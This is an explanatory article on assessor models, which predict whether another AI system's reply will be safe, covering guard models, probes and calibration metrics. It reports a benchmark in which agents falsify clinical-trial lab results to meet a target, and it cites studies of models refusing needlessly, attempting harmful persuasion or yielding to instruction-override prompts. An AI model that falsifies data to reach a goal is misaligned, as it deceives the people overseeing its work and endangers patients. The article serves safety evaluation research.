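# Assessor models: AI systems that predict whether another AI system will be safe, and how far their probabilities can be trusted

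## What is an assessor model?

An assessor model is an AI system that estimates how another AI system will do on a particular case, such as whether its answer will be correct or its behaviour safe. Suppose a company runs a chatbot under a written policy that forbids content such as abusive language and instructions for making weapons. When a user types a request, a second model reads it before the chatbot replies and estimates the chance that the reply will break the policy. The company's software lets the request through if the estimate is 3% and turns it away if the estimate is 80%. The second model is the assessor, and the chatbot, whose behaviour it predicts, is the subject system.

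The assessor predicts whether the chatbot will reply safely to a particular request. It doesn't write replies itself, and it may be far too small a model to write good ones. Ordinary testing gives less detail. If a company tests its chatbot on 10,000 requests and finds that 99% of the replies are safe, it has a useful estimate of the average but knows very little about which future requests will get unsafe replies.

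### Labels, scores and thresholds

An assessor usually learns its task from examples rather than hand-written rules. Each example pairs a past request with a label, "safe" or "unsafe" (often stored as 1 or 0), that records how the case turned out. After training on many examples, the assessor can score a new request, typically with a number between 0 and 1. A score that represents the chance of a bad outcome is called a risk score. The company picks a threshold for this score, and its software blocks requests above the threshold or sends them to a person. A lower threshold stops more unsafe requests but also more harmless ones.

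Commercial moderation services use probabilities and thresholds to decide what to flag or block. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a text scores 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content, and the service flags it only for hate. Developers who use Google's Gemini models can set the threshold. Google's *Safety settings* lists four grades of probability, from negligible to high, and the "Block most" option blocks everything graded low or higher.

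Such scores measure the probability of harm, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the slashing worse. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for cloud customers, describes a separate severity score, and a text can score low on one and high on the other. A company that blocks text based on probability alone treats a small chance of severe harm the same as a small chance of trivial harm. A score of 0.12 also doesn't guarantee that about 12% of texts with that score are violent. Developers have to check this property, called calibration, against real outcomes.

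### The 2022 definition

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the concept of an assessor model and wrote it as a conditional probability estimator that learns from test data:

R̂(r | π, μ)

Here r is a measured result of using the system. π (pi) is the subject system's profile, which is whatever description of it the assessor receives, and μ (mu) is the situation the system faces. The vertical bar means "given", and the hat over the R marks an estimate, since nobody can observe the true probabilities. The whole expression is the estimated probability of result r, given a system with profile π in situation μ. For the chatbot, r could be 1 when the reply keeps to the policy and 0 when it breaks it, π could record the chatbot's version and settings, and μ would be the user's request. An estimate of 0.97 for r = 1 is equivalent to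 a risk score of 0.03.

A follow-up study shows what these symbols look like as actual data. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, wanted to know in advance whether language models such as GPT-3 would correctly reformat dates, names, phone numbers and the like. They built a table in which every row was an evaluation record, ⟨π, μ, r⟩:

- π held facts about the language model, such as its architecture and its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).
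- μ held facts about the prompt, such as how many worked examples it contained and whether the text began with a digit.
- r was 1 if the output matched the correct string exactly and 0 otherwise, and it served as the label.

The assessor was trained on about 194,000 rows and tested on 38,000. It was a random forest, a fairly simple method that combines the votes of decision trees (100 in this case), while the largest subject system had 175 billion parameters. The assessor's designers could use any features that were available without running the subject system.

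*Beyond the high score* (2025), a paper on groups of AI agents, restates the definition so that r can be any measured outcome, not just a yes or a no. The assessor then estimates the probability of each possible value of r. If there are only two possible values, a single probability is enough.

Developers hold test cases back from training so that the results give a fair measure of the system, and then they usually reduce those results to an average. *Training on the Test Set*, by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, proposes also using the results to train a different model, called an assessor, and providing one for every deployed AI system. The title refers to a practice that machine-learning students are taught to avoid. The paper presents a research programme more than a finding, and it appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas.

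*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor as external to the system it assesses, ideally independent of it, and able to learn from the results of many systems at once, so an outside auditor could build one. The paper also notes that a language model's own probabilities for the next word may be well calibrated and still provide no estimate of whether the finished text will be toxic.

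### Predicting the outcome instead of the behaviour

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, gives the broadest account of the idea. All three people who wrote the 2022 definition are among its co-authors. The article separates the "base" problem, which is the task the subject system performs, from the "alt" problem of predicting how well the system will perform it. For example, if the base problem is driving a car to the mountains, the alt problem is estimating, before departure, whether the car will arrive safely. The article's general word for a good outcome is "validity", which can cover correctness, safety, fairness or even response time.

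The alt problem may be easier because it requires predicting only whether the outcome is safe. Forecasting everything a self-driving car does would also mean forecasting pedestrians and other drivers, much of whose behaviour no one can predict. Whether the car arrives safely may be largely predictable from the weather and the road. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some chance events, such as another driver's sudden swerve, remain unpredictable. They contrast their approach with Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals that would model the system's outputs, then the effects of those outputs on the world, then the value of those effects. An assessor instead predicts the outcome directly from the case.

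Easy prediction is no mark of quality, however. In another of their examples a language model routes consumer complaints to one of five departments. A router that always picks the right department is perfectly predictable, and so is one that always picks a wrong one. (Their figure for a third router, which picks at random, is hard to square with their own definition. They rate its predictability at 0.20, yet an assessor that answered "wrong" every time would be right in 80% of cases.)

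### When the prediction comes, and how far ahead it looks

The assessor in the opening case is anticipative, meaning it gives its estimate before the chatbot has produced anything. A reactive assessor also takes the output as input. Zhou and colleagues write an anticipative assessor's estimate as p̂(V | i, s, u), the probability of validity V given the instance i, the system s and the user u. They write a reactive assessor's estimate as p̂(V | i, o, s, u), where o is the output. Here i, s and V correspond to μ, π and r in the older formula.

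Seeing the output makes the judgement easier, especially for safety, because abuse is easier to recognise in a reply than to predict from an ambiguous request. But the subject system must run first. With a chatbot, this may add only expense and a short delay, provided that the reply is held back in the meantime. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores for both the request and the generated reply, and instructs them in its guide to review the results before showing the reply to a user or acting on it. An agent that carries out commands may already have deleted files by the time there is anything to inspect, so the useful estimate is the one made before it starts.

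Definitions differ on whether an assessor must make its prediction before the other system produces its output. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say it must, and they call systems that check finished outputs verifiers. A broader definition that covers both suits safety work better, because many safety products check both requests and replies.

The prediction horizon, h, is the time between the estimate and the outcome. The preprint of the same article, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts content moderation at h ≈ 0, because the reply follows within moments, and a car journey at h > 0. The horizon is far longer for questions such as how dependent a user will become on a chatbot, or how well a model that nobody has trained yet will perform. A long task also allows more than one forecast. A car journey, for example, can be treated as a single event with one outcome, or as a series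 of events, with new estimates along the way.

### Who makes the prediction

The predictor can be a person, the subject system itself or an external model. A student who decides not to trust a chatbot with a geometry problem is making an anticipative prediction. If the student reads the answer first and then rejects it, the prediction is reactive. The evidence suggests that people predict poorly. Zhou and colleagues report earlier work in which people's sense of how hard a question was predicted well whether language models would answer it correctly, but people made poor use of that sense when they had to spot errors. They also describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants distrusted the AI after a single mistake on a question that looked easy and trusted it too much after a single success on a hard one. The participants' forecasts had an average squared error of about 0.25,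 the same as answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

The subject system can predict its own success through the confidence it attaches to its answers. This takes almost no extra computation, but the system has to run first, and its confidence usually reflects whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. Zhou and colleagues also worry that the goals could conflict when developers optimise one model both to perform and to report on its performance.

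The word "assessor" normally refers to the external model. It can be trained on records like those in the table above, or it can be a general-purpose language model that is given a description of the case and asked for a forecast, without special training.

### The validity envelope

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the value of predictability with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, so a buyer comparing averages would see no difference, but the cars fail in different conditions. Car A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Predicting how C and D will perform requires knowing both. No simple function of fog and bends can capture when E and F fail, if there is a pattern at all.

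A passenger who knows the route can therefore learn a good deal about a trip in car A before setting off, and next to nothing about a trip in car F. The cars are an illustration and not an experiment, but they bring out a point that the formal definition makes exact. Unpredictability is relative to the predictors on offer:

ℚ = min over p̂ in F of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

F is a family of assessors, such as those that fit one S-shaped (logistic) curve to one feature. S is a loss, or penalty, that grows as the forecast moves away from the observed outcome v, and 𝔼 is the average over cases. ℚ is the smallest average penalty that any assessor in the family can achieve. ℚ is low for cars A and B when assessors can use one feature, and allowing a second feature lowers it for C and D too. Cars E and F remain unpredictable to this kind of assessor, though a more powerful one, or one with better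 features, might find a pattern in their failures.

An assessor can help identify a system's validity envelope, the conditions under which good results can be expected and reliably predicted. Formally, the envelope is the largest set of cases for which expected validity is at least some level ω (omega) and the assessor's average loss is at most some level σ (sigma). Without the ω requirement, the envelope could consist of roads where a car predictably crashes. The σ requirement is needed because expected validity in this formula is the assessor's own estimate, so an over-optimistic assessor could otherwise extend the envelope to roads where the car fails. An operator who knows the envelope can keep the car inside it and refuse other trips, which can make an unreliable machine usable.

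Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that predictability should take priority over performance. The six cars support only the weaker claim that a buyer should prefer the predictable car when the averages are equal, which they seldom are in real choices. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for AI agents that included navigation tasks, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. The article suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice, but that would depend on how bad an unforeseen failure is compared with a refused task.

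### Guard models, judges and probes

Most systems that now do this work in AI safety go by other names, such as guard models. A guard model is usually a language model with extra training to label prompts or responses under a written policy. It is roughly anticipative when it is given only the prompt and reactive when it is also given the response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels both prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or controversial, and *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes several others that check both sides of a conversation. A label on a prompt may not amount to a prediction about a particular chatbot, which matters for distinguishing assessors from ordinary classifiers.

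A judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output, so it is reactive. For example, the judge in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) receives a guard model's label and explanation along with the true ones. It answers "Correct" only if the guard model's label matches the true label and the explanation fits that label.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the subject system's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes often detect trouble earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. Zhou and colleagues count probes among the external predictors, but probes are less independent than "external" suggests. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal geometry of one particular version of the model.

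## How does an assessor differ from an ordinary classifier?

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups, as a spam filter sorts email. Developers fit an assessor in the same way. *Beyond the high score* describes an assessor with two possible outcomes as solving a standard yes-or-no prediction problem, and the assessor in *Reject Before You Run* was a random forest, a method far older than the word "assessor". One could therefore object that an assessor is just a classifier and that the name adds nothing.

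The objection is right about the fitting. Whether it is right about the rest depends mainly on what the labels record.

### The same request, different outcomes

A spam filter predicts a label that depends only on the email, so a person can decide the label by reading the message. A person can label a prompt this way too, since a request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi is malicious whichever chatbot receives it. But one chatbot may refuse the request and another may comply, so developers have to run the chatbot and read its reply to label the outcome.

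In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared how often prompts were malicious with how often the replies were harmful. They put 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and got 41,944 usable prompt-reply pairs. Each prompt was already labelled benign or malicious in its source dataset. A language model then labelled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked a sample of 1,050. About 53% of the prompts were malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful.

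The prompt labels matched the reply labels in 50.46% of pairs. That sounds like a coin toss, but the figure is easy to misread. With 47% of the prompts benign and so few replies harmful, agreement could not have gone above about 51% even if every harmful reply had followed a malicious prompt. The published totals imply that at least 95% of them did. So the prompt labels missed very few harmful replies. Their weakness is that a company acting on them would block far too much, because at least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe. (Many of the "malicious" prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, which is different from asking for something harmful, and this accounts for some of the mismatch.)

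The failures also differed from model to model. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these, and all seven failed on 18. A filter that blocked exactly these 509 prompts for every model would stop 3,563 replies, of which 1,535 (43%) would have been harmful. To block fewer harmless replies and still stop every harmful one, the filter would have to take into account which model was about to answer.

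Agents differ even more. For *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models through the same 40 workplace scenarios, each with two wordings of the instructions. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can falsify the other patients' lab results. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. A classifier that read only the scenario would give both models the same score.

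### Labels expire

When a company updates its chatbot, its old labels describe a system that it no longer runs. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) studied whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics. It compared three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released between March and June 2025. On some of the worst topics, the last version tried about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones, so an assessor trained on the earlier records would have greatly overestimated how often it would try. Updates can change behaviour in either direction. Li and colleagues also tested the predecessors of nine of their models, and the violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often by default than their predecessors, and a newer Qwen model refused more.

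Old labels may still keep some value after an update. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than across families. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of needless refusals on one test rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and unsafe output stayed below 0.12%. But these are averages, and an assessor needs labels for individual cases. A family's average can stay the same while its failures move to different prompts, and developers can check for this only by rerunning some of the old cases on the new version.

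### Facts about the subject system

Unlike a classifier that only reads text, an assessor can use information about the subject system and past results. Its inputs can include a profile of the system, as in the 2022 definition by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. If it is trained on records from many systems, it can use one system's results to help predict another's. For instance, if stronger models fail on a task, a weaker one will probably fail too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a moderation filter could also use the safety scores of a chatbot's past replies to similar prompts.

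Results from the Animal-AI Olympics, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce, suggest how much it helps to know which agent is being assessed. The task was to predict whether each agent would succeed at each navigation problem. Predictions based on the overall success rate of all agents had an average squared error of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate reduced the error to 0.176, and adding features of the problem reduced it to 0.148. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which agent was running. If the agents had been more alike, the problem's features would presumably have mattered more.

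However, this input is optional. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, defines an assessor for one language model as a function from the case alone to a number between 0 and 1. With a single subject system, a column describing it would have the same entry in every row. Only the labels then depend on the subject, and the only way to tell the finished assessor from a text classifier is to find out where its labels came from.

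### One reply is one draw

A chatbot normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities that it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal now and a harmful reply an hour later. The correct answer for a prompt is then a probability, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write in essentially this form:

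Q(c) = P[ h(x; c) = 1 ], with x drawn from p(· | c)

Here c is the prompt, p(· | c) is the model's distribution over possible replies, x is one reply drawn from that distribution, and h is a judge's verdict, equal to 1 if the reply is harmful.

A single refusal is weak evidence about Q. If the probability of harm is q, the chance of n safe replies in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on q is 0.95 after one refusal, about 0.14 after 20 and about 0.0003 after 10,000.

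For most prompts, one reply is still a decent guide to what the model usually does. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four fairly small models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, were unstable, meaning they got more than one verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 92.5% of the time. The instability was concentrated in unclear cases. For Llama, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Larsen acknowledges that some of the changes in verdict were errors by the judge.

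Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model should always take its most probable token, doesn't remove failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 replies per prompt and found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. (These pooled rates don't show whether a few prompts fail every time or many fail occasionally.)

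Matching the usual verdict is the wrong test for rare harm, though. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, its usual verdict is "refusal" and almost every sample will agree. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful queries and drew 10,000 replies to each from five models. They compared this with the common practice of checking one reply made of the most probable tokens:

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one attempt | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
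|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tie on one attempt end up ten points apart. The right-hand column needs caution, because a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would, through those errors alone, record at least one "harmful" reply for about 63% of queries. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge is usually more accurate than that, but the cases with only one or two flagged replies are uncertain.

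Such small probabilities matter at scale because a model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will give one harmful reply a day on average. The probabilities are also sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the queries without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm, and the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised the probability from 0.0002 to 0.45. An assessor that gives paraphrases similar scores will miss these differences.

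Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated the probability of a harmful continuation from the model's own token probabilities instead of by sampling. Four models gave no harmful reply to any of 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most probable token. Their estimated probability of a harmful continuation was still 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The calculation followed only the two most likely tokens at each step, for eight steps, so it covers only how replies begin and leaves out less likely openings. On variants of 30 of the requests, the estimates tracked actual behaviour fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73 with the share of harmful replies in 100 samples.

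Ordinary classifiers often learn from noisy labels too, and an assessor trained on one reply per prompt can still learn the right probabilities if it sees enough similar prompts. But randomness limits how good its forecasts can be. If a prompt's true probability of harm is 0.3, the best possible forecast is 0.3, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of training will lower. And where harm occurs once in 10,000 replies, a training set with one reply per prompt will contain almost no examples of it.

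### What the reply adds

A classifier that sees the reply should do much better, because the randomness has already been resolved. Mishra and colleagues tested this with five classifiers trained on their pairs of prompts and replies. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the harmful pairs while flagging fewer safe ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores would get about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs in the test data.

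Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51, and more than half of the replies they would have blocked were safe. Given the reply as well, they scored 0.65 to 0.71. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05 to 0.885, the highest score. The prompt-only scores probably understate how well an assessor could predict from the prompt, because Mishra and colleagues trained the classifiers with the reply and withheld it only in the test, and the inputs didn't include which of the seven models would answer. They didn't test an assessor trained to predict from the prompt and the model's identity.

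Mishra and colleagues showed the classifiers growing portions of each reply, in steps of 10%. Four of the five made most of their improvement within the first 10%. After 30%, the classifiers had reached roughly 85–95% of their full-reply scores, with Llama Guard 3 at about 0.78. This fits the fact that a chatbot's refusal is usually recognisable from its opening words. The results suggest that a monitor could stop a bad reply partway through, but a live monitor can't tell when 30% of a reply has arrived, because the final length is unknown. Mishra and colleagues didn't run such a monitor, so it is also unclear how many safe replies it would cut off.

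### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques also give each case a score and trigger an action when the score passes a threshold, but the score measures something different in each.

| Method | What it estimates | What settles whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Whether a text has a property, such as being a malicious request | A reading of the text |
| Assessor | Whether a given system's result will be safe or correct | What that system does |
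| A model's own uncertainty | Whether the model's own answer is correct | The correct answer |
| Detector of unusual inputs | Whether an input is unlike the training data | What the training data contained |
| Classifier that may abstain | The label, unless the classifier is too unsure | The correct label |

A model's own uncertainty is the closest thing to an assessor's prediction, but Broadwater points out that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee safety and high uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean failure. Assessors are also trained models, so they have uncertainty problems of their own. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared six algorithms for yes-or-no classification on synthetic data. All were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test cases, but none of the deep-learning methods consistently reflected the lack of evidence when inputs were unlike the training data.

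Detectors of unusual inputs are meant to catch that situation. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines such a detector as a rule that flags an input x when a score s(x, f) reaches a threshold λ, where "unusual" is relative to the training set of the model f. But whether an input is unusual is a separate question from whether the model will respond safely. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request in a dialect it has rarely seen and comply with one that is entirely familiar. Many detectors also don't measure unusualness directly. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), they measure whether the model's internal features look atypical or its predictions look unconfident, and a strange input may cause neither. Such a detector could still be used with an assessor to warn that the assessor's score may be unreliable.

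Classifiers that can abstain date back to work by Chow in 1957. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (2023) describes a recipe called reject-or-classify, in which the program computes an uncertainty score and gives no label when the score is too high. In a guard model, this score measures uncertainty about whether a prompt breaks the policy and doesn't predict what the chatbot would do with the prompt. But if developers train the abstention rule on records of where the classifier was right and wrong, the rule is an assessor and the classifier is its subject system.

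### Which guard models are assessors?

A guard model is a text classifier if it reads only the prompt and was trained on prompts labeled before any chatbot had answered them. Prompt-injection detectors are text classifiers in this sense, and so are Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard when they label a prompt under a policy. Their scores can serve as rough forecasts of whether a reply will be harmful, because harmful replies to benign prompts are rare. But the scores don't depend on which chatbot will answer.

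Guard models that read the finished reply count as reactive assessors under the broad definition. When the reply comes from a chatbot, such a guard is in practice a text classifier, because the same words from a different chatbot would deserve the same label. With an agent there may be more left to predict, because a record of its commands doesn't always show their consequences.

In the strict sense, an assessor predicts what a particular AI system will do and learns from what that system has done. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Wang and colleagues ran two chatbots on five safety benchmarks, had three judges label the complete replies, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. For each chatbot, they then trained a predictor that reads its internal activity just after the first token and estimates whether the final reply will be harmful. On one benchmark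 with Llama-3.1-8B, ForeSight scored 78.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Qwen3Guard scored 65.4 and Llama Guard 3 scored 54.4, although both saw the prompt and the first ten tokens. A text classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels, using those ten tokens, scored only 37.7, so the labels don't explain the whole gap. ForeSight still falls short of the definition given by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, because it needs the chatbot to start replying and requires access to the chatbot's internals.

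Developers can turn a text classifier into an assessor by changing its training labels. Mishra and colleagues tested a DeBERTa model built to detect prompt injections, which scored 0.07 on their data from the prompt alone. After training on the seven models' replies, the same architecture scored 0.44. It then predicted the average risk across those seven models, though not the risk from any one of them. When a company replaces its chatbot, it has to collect an assessor's training labels again, or at least check them against the new model, whereas a text classifier's labels remain valid.

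## How are predictive power and calibration measured?

Once developers have labels for the chatbot they run, they can check an assessor's scores against what happened, looking for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how consistently unsafe cases get higher scores than safe ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of unsafe cases.

Take a made-up test of 100 requests in which the assessor uses only two risk scores:

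| Risk score | Requests | Unsafe replies | Observed share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Of the 100 replies, 16 are unsafe, a base rate of 16%. The scores discriminate fairly well, because a request scored 0.90 is 12 times as likely to get an unsafe reply as one scored 0.05. Their calibration is mixed, because the score of 0.05 is exactly right but the score of 0.90 is much too high.

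Neither predictive power nor calibration implies the other. An assessor that gave all 100 requests a score of 0.16 would be calibrated, because 16 of them lead to unsafe replies, but its scores would be no help in deciding which requests to block. Another assessor might give 0.51 to each of the 16 unsafe cases and 0.49 to each of the 84 safe ones. It would rank the cases perfectly, and a threshold of 0.50 would catch every unsafe reply without a false alarm. But its scores would be very poor probabilities, because they put the risk at about 50% in every case.

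A company that blocks the riskiest 1% of requests only needs the assessor to rank requests correctly by risk. If the company multiplies the risk score by the cost of a failure, or combines it with an estimate from another system, the score has to be a well-calibrated probability.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its observed share of unsafe cases on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, one point is on the diagonal at (0.05, 0.05), and the other is well below it at (0.90, 0.60), so the assessor overestimates the risk in that bin.

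Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average score, not its midpoint, because the scores may bunch at one end. Lane's diagram also has error bars, which matter here because a share of 12 out of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The true share could easily be 50% or 70%, but is unlikely to be 90%.

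Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, ȳ_b is the observed share of unsafe cases in the bin and c̄_b is the bin's average score. In the example, ECE = 0.8 × |0.05 − 0.05| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.06.

The scores are off by six percentage points on average, but all of that error comes from the 20 high-scored requests, which are off by 30 points and are the ones the company would act on. ECE weights each bin by its size, so the same 20 requests among 10,000 would add only 0.06 percentage points.

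Small probabilities cause a similar problem. Lane points out that predicting 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01 adds very little to ECE, although it understates the risk tenfold. An assessor for rare harms can therefore have an ECE near zero and still be badly wrong about how often harm occurs. One alternative is the maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap in any bin (0.30 in the example), but on a small test it depends heavily on where the bin boundaries are set.

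### How the bins change the answer

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose ten of the 20 high-scored requests had a score of 0.81 and all ten were unsafe, while the other ten had a score of 0.99 and only two were unsafe. The average score is still 0.90, and 12 are still unsafe. With five bins of equal width, both groups fall in the top bin, where their opposite errors partly cancel, and the ECE is still 0.06. With ten bins, the groups separate, the gaps are 0.19 and 0.79, and the ECE rises to 0.098.

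Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If the 100 scores in the original example differed slightly in a later decimal place and each request had its own bin, the observed share in every bin would be either 0 or 1. The ECE would be about 0.16, and even the 80 well-calibrated requests would show an average gap of 0.095.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and reports that bins with equal numbers of cases give less bias than bins of equal width. But equal-count bins are awkward for risk scores, because if 99% of requests score near zero, the top tenth of requests mixes a few high scores with many low ones.

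Comparing ECE between studies is harder still. Lane notes that the measured value falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the bias in the estimate also depends on the model's accuracy, which can distort comparisons between strong and weak models. Some researchers fit a smooth curve instead of using bins, but *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that they then have to choose how much to smooth. The problem may have no complete solution, since *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the error without making assumptions about the data. An ECE figure means little without the number and type of bins and the size of the test set, and small differences between assessors are best ignored.

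### When errors on "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts cancel

Studies of guard models often sort cases by the model's confidence in its verdict instead of by risk score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this method to measure the calibration of nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A risk score of 0.05 becomes a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.95, and a score of 0.90 becomes an "unsafe" verdict with confidence 0.90. The analyst then compares confidence with the share of verdicts that are correct.

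For the 100 requests above, the result is again 0.06. But the convention can hide a consistent error. For example, an assessor might give 100 requests a risk score of 0.10 and another 100 a score of 0.90, when none of the first group and 80 of the second are unsafe. It overstates the risk by 0.10 in both groups, so the ECE based on risk scores is 0.10. As verdicts, all 200 have confidence 0.90. All 100 "safe" verdicts and 80 of the 100 "unsafe" ones are correct, which is exactly 90% of the total, so the ECE based on verdicts is zero.

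Lane notes that checking each class separately prevents this kind of cancellation. With only two labels, binning by the risk score is enough. Errors can still cancel across different kinds of request, for instance if the scores are too high for medical questions and too low for questions about weapons. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin into two groups whose outcomes differ as much as possible. This can expose such errors, but the analyst needs the requests' content as well as the scores.

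### Proper scoring rules

ECE gives the useless constant forecast of 0.16 a perfect result, so developers also need a measure that rewards discrimination. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average squared error:

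BS = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the risk score for case i, and y_i is 1 if the case was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. If the true probability of harm is q and the assessor states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assessor's prediction p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the true risk is 0.3 and the penalty is absolute error instead of squared error, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Training an assessor on absolute error would therefore teach it to report zero for every risk below one half. The plain error rate is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains that it depends only on which side of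 one half the forecast is on, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules for the loss S in their definition of unpredictability.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the assessor gave to what happened. When a case turns out to be safe, the penalty is 2.3 for a risk score of 0.90, 6.9 for a score of 0.999 and infinite for a score of 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Lane warns that a single case can dominate the result, which is a concern when some labels are wrong.

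In the running example, the 80 low-scored requests contribute 4 × 0.95² + 76 × 0.05² = 3.80, and the 20 high-scored ones contribute 12 × 0.10² + 8 × 0.90² = 6.60. The total is 10.40, so the Brier score is 0.104. (Some papers add up the squared errors for both labels, which would double it.)

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.104 is hard to interpret alone. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a split, due to Murphy in 1973, into three parts:

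BS = Σ_k (n_k/N)(f_k − ō_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(ō_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Each group k contains the n_k cases with score f_k. The observed share of unsafe cases is ō_k in group k and ō overall.

- **Reliability** is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good.
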